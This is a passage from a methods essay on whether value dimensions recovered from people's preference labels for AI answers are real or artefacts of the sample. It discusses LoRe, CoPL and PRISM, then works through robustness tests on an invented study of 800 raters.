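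This is the only kind of link in PRISM, where no two people share an item. After learning from fewer than four choices per person, *LoRe* reportedly predicted 71.0% of people's other choices in PRISM, compared with 62.5% for a model that ignored who was choosing. The formatting bug that Eldagla and colleagues found in the released code makes this gain hard to trust. *LoRe* also did well with synthetic users, scoring 94% against 86% when their tastes differed most. But each synthetic user's taste was a weighted sum of the scores from ten existing reward models, which is almost exactly the structure *LoRe* assumes.

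The method can only find differences that the embeddings express. If the embeddings barely reflect how much two answers differ in deference to authority, no choice of weights will produce an authority dimension. The method can also miss opposite loadings when the texts are similar. For example, the program would probably give similar loadings to the funeral prompts about the priest and the employer, which would blur the contrast between faith and authority.

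*LoRe* also requires each person's weights to be positive and add up to 1, so two opposed camps need a dimension each. Freedman drops this requirement, so weights can be negative and the two camps can be at opposite ends of the same dimension.

*CoPL* (collaborative preference learning; Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) first links raters through their choices, without using the text. It builds a graph that connects each rater to the answers they chose and the answers they rejected. A neural network then repeatedly updates each rater's position from the answers they judged, and each answer's position from the raters who judged it. If Ana and Dev have no items in common, but both share some with Ben, the network can still learn something about how Ana and Dev compare. A language model then learns to use these positions to predict people's choices on new texts.

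They tested the method on 10,000 simulated users and 25,993 pairs of answers. Each user labelled only 8 or 16 pairs, so for any two pairs, the expected number of users who labelled both was less than 0.004. The network still correctly predicted 84% to 90% of users' choices on other pairs. Accuracy fell to about 62% to 64% when the language model predicted choices on texts outside the survey. With four groups of users, a model that ignored who was choosing reached only 56% to 57%, and replacing the positions from the network with ordinary learned ones removed nearly all of the language model's advantage over it.

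These differences were easy to find. The simulated users belonged to two or four groups, each of which prioritized a different quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. Principal component analysis could not have found a faint difference in data this sparse. Even if every item had a loading of 0.3, the left-hand side of the threshold condition would be about 0.45 with 8 labels per user and 0.89 with 16. Choi and colleagues didn't test whether their network does better with faint differences.

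CoPL could also misplace people with unusual combinations of views. It estimates a new rater's position by averaging the positions of existing raters who made similar choices. A devout rater who distrusts authority may have no close match in the data. The average would then put her between devout people who respect authority and secular people who distrust it, although she shares only her faith with the first group and only her distrust with the second.

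## How can one test whether a recovered dimension is an artefact of the sample?

A dimension may reflect what raters value, or it may come from a few peculiar prompts, the mix of topics or how the answers were written. These causes need different tests. To show how the tests work, we follow one dimension through all of them in a study with invented numbers.

In the study, 800 raters all judge the same 200 prompts. A researcher drew the prompts from one company's log, in proportion to how often people ask about each of ten topics. She finds a dimension that loads most heavily on prompts about work, where raters at one end keep choosing answers that advise the user to defer to the boss. She calls it "authority". A smaller dimension concerns faith. As before, the noise has a variance of 1, and the size of a dimension is the sum of its squared loadings.

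| Topic | Prompts | Loading on authority | Loading on faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 60 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Medicine | 20 | 0.2 | 0 |
| School | 20 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Grief | 5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Weddings | 5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Five other topics | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Size of the dimension | | 7.0 | 0.9 |

### Comparing the dimension with random data

Parallel analysis needs no new labels, so it makes sense to do it first. Within each column of the label matrix, the researcher shuffles the labels among the raters who judged that prompt. This keeps each prompt's split between the two answers but removes any tendency of the same people to take the same side on several prompts. She analyses the shuffled matrix as she did the original, records the eigenvalues, and repeats the whole procedure a few hundred times. The first dimension passes if its eigenvalue is higher than the largest eigenvalue in 95% of the shuffled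 matrices. She compares the second dimension with the second-largest eigenvalues, and so on.

In the invented study, the largest eigenvalue in the shuffled tables is about 2.3 and the one for authority is 8.3, so authority passes easily. A pass only means that raters' choices are correlated across prompts, so five rewordings of the question about tipping would pass too. A failure means that the dimension is too weak to distinguish from noise with this many raters, though it may still exist. Small dimensions can also fail wrongly, because shuffling turns a large dimension's variance into extra noise. Subtracting the large dimension's contribution before shuffling avoids this.

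### Two samples of prompts, one group of raters

To check whether the dimension depends on particular prompts, the researcher needs two separate samples from the same frame, both judged by the same raters. She can divide her 200 prompts into two samples of 100, splitting each topic's prompts between them, and analyse each sample separately.

She can't compare the loadings from the two analyses. A loading belongs to a prompt, and the samples have no prompts in common, so no loading in one list has a partner in the other. But every rater has an estimated position in both analyses, so she can correlate the positions. (She ignores the sign, because it is arbitrary which end of a dimension is positive.)

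Even for a real dimension, the correlation will be below 1, because positions estimated from a limited number of prompts are noisy. With plenty of raters, it should be roughly:

expected correlation = size / (1 + size)

where the size is that of the dimension in each sample. Authority has a size of 3.5 in each half, so the correlation should be about 0.78. If it is, the dimension doesn't depend on individual prompts. A correlation near zero would suggest that each analysis had picked up peculiarities of its own prompts. However, a real dimension with a size of 0.5 in each half would reach only 0.33, so a low correlation may just mean that there were too few prompts.

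Near-duplicates can spoil this test. If two of the five versions of the tipping question are in one half and three in the other, raters' average answers to the two groups will also correlate at 0.78. The researcher should therefore keep rewordings of a question in the same half.

With several dimensions, the axes may not match even if both samples reveal the same differences. Suppose one sample returns faith and authority, and the other returns two equal blends of them. Each axis then correlates at only 0.71 with each axis from the other sample. Canonical correlation avoids this problem by taking a weighted combination of each sample's dimensions, with the weights chosen so that the two combinations correlate as highly as possible. It then finds the next-best pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Without noise, both canonical correlations in this example would be 1, because the two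 pairs of dimensions span the same plane.

A fixed cut-off for canonical correlations would be misleading, because the method maximises the correlation between the two samples and so produces a positive one even from noise. The highest canonical correlation would be about 0.06 with 800 raters and two meaningless dimensions from each sample, but about 0.55 with 100 raters and ten such dimensions from each. A researcher can find the chance level for her own study by shuffling the raters in one sample and recalculating.

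### Leaving out one topic at a time

To see whether a single topic is responsible for the dimension, the researcher removes that topic and repeats the analysis on the remaining prompts, then does the same for every other topic. The remaining prompts are in both the full and the reduced analysis, so this time she can compare loadings. The usual measure is Tucker's congruence coefficient. If xᵢ and yᵢ are the loadings of prompt i in the two analyses:

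congruence = sum of xᵢyᵢ / √(sum of xᵢ² × sum of yᵢ²)

Tucker's congruence coefficient is 1 if the two sets of loadings are proportional and −1 if they are proportional with opposite signs. Lovik, Nassiri and colleagues (2020), in *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching*, report that researchers have proposed cut-offs from 0.80 to 0.95. Researchers generally agree that two factors with a coefficient below 0.80 are different, but they agree much less about higher values.

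Their own data show how unreliable a cut-off can be. They had personality questionnaires from 7,533 members of 4,460 families, drew 1,000 random subsets with one person per family, and extracted five factors from each. In 449 of the subsets, the factors came out in a different order than in the first subset, so researchers have to match factors before comparing them. The coefficients for correctly matched factors ranged from 0.47 to almost 1, and no cut-off worked in every case.

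The coefficient is also too high when most loadings have the same sign. If two unrelated dimensions have only positive loadings, with an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.15, their congruence will be about 0.80. Rotating one set of axes to fit the other before comparing them raises the coefficient further. It is better to compare the coefficient with chance values, which Korth and Tucker (1975) estimated by simulation in *The Distribution of Chance Congruence Coefficients from Simulated Data*.

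Lovik and colleagues suggest ignoring the sign of each product xᵢyᵢ, which helps if one analysis has reversed some of a questionnaire's items. This would be a mistake for value dimensions. One axis might run from devout people who respect authority to secular people who distrust it, and another from devout people who distrust authority to secular people who respect it. Their loadings could be identical except for the signs on the office prompts, and the modified coefficient would then be 1.

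Without the work prompts, the size of the authority dimension falls from 7.0 to 1.6, still well above the detection threshold of 0.42 for 140 prompts and 800 raters. If the congruence on those 140 prompts is 0.9, work accounts for over three-quarters of the dimension's size, but the dimension exists without it. If the dimension had disappeared, "authority" would have been too broad a name for a disagreement about bosses. The researcher would learn almost nothing from removing a topic such as cooking, since none of its prompts load on authority. She can also leave out one task type, one language, or one model's answers at a time.

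### Reweighting from usage to equal coverage

She sampled in proportion to use, so 30% of her prompts are about work. She can reweight the prompts using their inclusion probabilities to see how the dimensions would look if every topic counted equally. Each work prompt then counts a third as much, and each prompt about grief or weddings counts four times as much. Authority shrinks from 7.0 to 3.4, while faith grows from 0.9 to 3.6 and becomes the larger of the two.

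She should apply the weights to the squared loadings, not to the labels. Scaling up the labels on the ten prompts about grief and weddings would also scale up their noise, and principal component analysis might then return that noise as a dimension.

A dimension passes if it is sizeable under both weightings, as authority is. Authority's rank does not pass, so the researcher can call it the largest dimension only if she adds that she weighted prompts by how often people send them. A dimension that nearly vanishes under equal coverage may still be real, but it is prominent because of a few popular topics. The reweighted size of faith is much less certain than that of authority because it is estimated from ten prompts.

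### Predicting choices on a topic that played no part in the fit

If the dimension reflects a lasting difference between people, it should help predict their choices on new topics. To test this, the researcher estimates everyone's position without using the medical prompts. She then uses half of the raters to estimate each medical prompt's average and its loading on those positions, and predicts the choices of the other half. For comparison, she also predicts their choices from the averages alone.

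The improvement will look small, because with a loading of 0.2, even exact knowledge of a rater's position would explain only about 4% of the variance in the medical labels. The estimated positions explain about 3%, close to that maximum, so authority passes. If there were no improvement, the dimension wouldn't extend to medicine. That would be acceptable, since few differences matter to every topic, and in this study authority would fail on seven of the ten topics. But if it failed on every topic except work, it would be a dimension about work.

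Passing the test doesn't confirm that the dimension is named correctly. On Community Notes, a second dimension passed a similar test, but this didn't establish that the dimension represented trust in institutions.

### Repeating the study with a second frame

The items so far have all come from one company's log and one set of answers. The researcher now asks members of the public for prompts, as PRISM did, and has a different group of models write the answers. The same 800 raters judge 100 of these new items. Twenty are about work, ten about medicine and ten about school, and the loadings are the same as before, so the new dimension has a size of 2.6.

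When the two samples differ in size, the expected correlation between positions is the square root of the product of the two samples' values of size/(1 + size). Here that is √(7.0/8.0 × 2.6/3.6), or about 0.79. If she finds a correlation of 0.56, dividing it by 0.79 to allow for noise gives about 0.7. The square of that is about 0.5, so the two dimensions share only about half their variance.

She rereads the original items and finds that in those on work, medicine and school, the deferential answer was nearly always the shorter one. The dimension she had called "authority" was an equal mixture of respect for authority and a preference for short answers. The other tests couldn't have revealed this, because the two were confounded in every topic where the dimension appeared.

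If the correlation had been close to 0.79, she could have concluded that the dimension didn't depend on that log or its answers. Because she changed both, a failure doesn't show which one is responsible. To find out, she could have the new models answer the old prompts, much as Zhang, Milli and colleagues kept PRISM's prompts and changed the answers. She also needs the same raters, or at least some of the same prompts, in both studies. If both the raters and the prompts differ, she can't match positions or loadings, and can only read the items and judge whether the dimensions seem alike.

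### Checking for shared wording

Items can also cluster because they use the same words. Feng, Shafiei and colleagues (2026), in *When Respondents Are Scarce*, measured the extent of this in the text of three questionnaires. The main one had 38 items on nine aspects of how industrial parks use resources. The other two were a survey of US federal employees and a test of vocational interests. For each questionnaire, they embedded the items and compared the average similarity between items meant to measure the same thing with the average between items meant to measure different things. The block contrast is the difference between these averages divided by the standard deviation of all the similarities.

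They then predicted the similarities from surface features alone, such as shared words, shared openings and length. These predictions reproduced 82.9% of the original block contrast in the main questionnaire, and 76.3% and 79.7% in the other two. They also had a language model rewrite every item 30 times without the questionnaire's stock phrases, and averaged the embeddings of the rewrites. The contrast then fell to 83.7% of its original size in the main questionnaire, but rose by 7% in the survey of federal employees and by 27% in the vocational test.

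In the main questionnaire, the shares of 82.9% and 83.7% add up to far more than 100% because items about the same subject naturally share words. The shares therefore don't divide the structure into four-fifths wording and one-fifth meaning, and Feng and colleagues conclude only that wording explains part of it. The effect also varied widely within the main questionnaire, where one of the nine groups of items kept only 23.9% of its contrast after paraphrasing. The researchers used one paraphrasing model and one embedding model, and didn't preregister the study.

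These figures describe similarities between texts, not correlations between people's answers, but they show that a set of items can look well organised before anyone has answered it. A researcher who clusters prompts by their embeddings, or estimates loadings from them, as *LoRe* does, could therefore conclude that prompts share a subject when they only share a stock phrase.

Paraphrasing can also help check human labels. The researcher writes three versions of every prompt and its answers, checks that the meaning is the same, and shows each rater one version at random. Showing a rater all three would create the same problem as the five questions about tipping. With 800 raters, about 267 see each version, so the loading of a single version has a typical error of 0.06. The average over the 60 work prompts has an error of about 0.01. If that average stays near 0.3 in all three versions, wording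 isn't responsible for the dimension. If it falls to 0.1 when the phrase "your manager is entitled to" is removed, raters were mostly reacting to the phrase.

### New prompts as well as new people

Researchers usually replicate a study by repeating it with new participants. Westfall, Judd and Kenny (2015) argue in *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* that replications should sample new stimuli too. Their example is the risky shift, the finding that groups make riskier decisions than individuals. Almost all research on it used the same set of stimuli, which later proved highly unrepresentative. They also point out that adding participants without adding stimuli typically won't bring a study's statistical power close to 100%.

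In the invented study, another 5,000 raters would judge the original items much as the first 800 did, and would reproduce the mixture of authority and brevity almost perfectly. New items exposed the mixture. Westfall and colleagues also discuss combining old stimuli with new ones. This would suit a study of values well, because the researcher could compare loadings on the old prompts and use the new ones to test whether the dimension extends beyond the old set.

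Researchers who sample stimuli usually use a random-effects model, which treats the stimuli in a study as random draws from a larger population. Yarkoni, in *The generalizability crisis*, argues that psychologists make verbal claims much broader than their statistical models can support. Lakens, Tunç and Tunç (2022) object in *There is no generalizability crisis* that nobody can define the full set of ways to measure a psychological concept, and that a concept can't be reduced to the ways of measuring it.

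Their objection is strong against a researcher who thinks up 200 prompts about authority and analyses them as a random sample, because the only population they could represent is the prompts she might have thought of. She can avoid this problem by stating her sampling frame and limiting her claim to it. For example, one company's log for March is a finite list, so if she draws from it at random, the population is well defined. She can then say how large a dimension is among the messages in that log, with the answers she used, but not how much people differ over authority in general, however many messages she draws.

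This reply doesn't address the point that a concept is more than its measures. A random sample from the log can show that a dimension exists there, but not that the dimension is about authority. To test that, the researcher has to choose prompts that would distinguish authority from other explanations.

In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn (2025) recommends choosing stimuli to help show why an effect occurs, rather than to represent all the stimuli left out. Five to ten can be more than enough for this purpose. However, *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* cites simulations suggesting that it may take more than 100 to detect small effects that depend on differences between stimuli. In *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* (2025), Simonsohn, Andres Montealegre and Ioannis Evangelidis propose a systematic way to select stimuli from strata and a form for disclosing how researchers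 did it.

They also recommend looking at the result for each stimulus, not only the average. Simonsohn reanalysed a study in which people read 20 scenarios and judged whether it was acceptable to reveal someone's secret misdeed. On average, they found it more acceptable when the misdeed was intentional, but nearly half of the scenarios didn't show this effect. The effect was largest in a scenario about a man who had cut himself, and Simonsohn wonders whether participants wanted to get him help rather than see him punished.

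The researcher should check the loadings in the same way. If all 60 work prompts had a true loading of 0.3, the estimates from 800 raters would range from about 0.22 to 0.38. A prompt with an estimate of 0.6 probably brings out something besides the shared dimension, and she should read it closely. A plot of the loadings wouldn't show whether the dimension mixes respect for authority with a preference for short answers, because that mixture affects all the work prompts alike. To separate the two, she could add ten work prompts on which the deferential answer is the longer one. Raters who respect authority would then answer differently from those who merely like short answers, and the contrast between the two groups would have a size of 0.9, above the threshold of 0.51. Adding another 200 prompts from the log, with answers written in the same way as the first 200, would leave the two groups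 indistinguishable.
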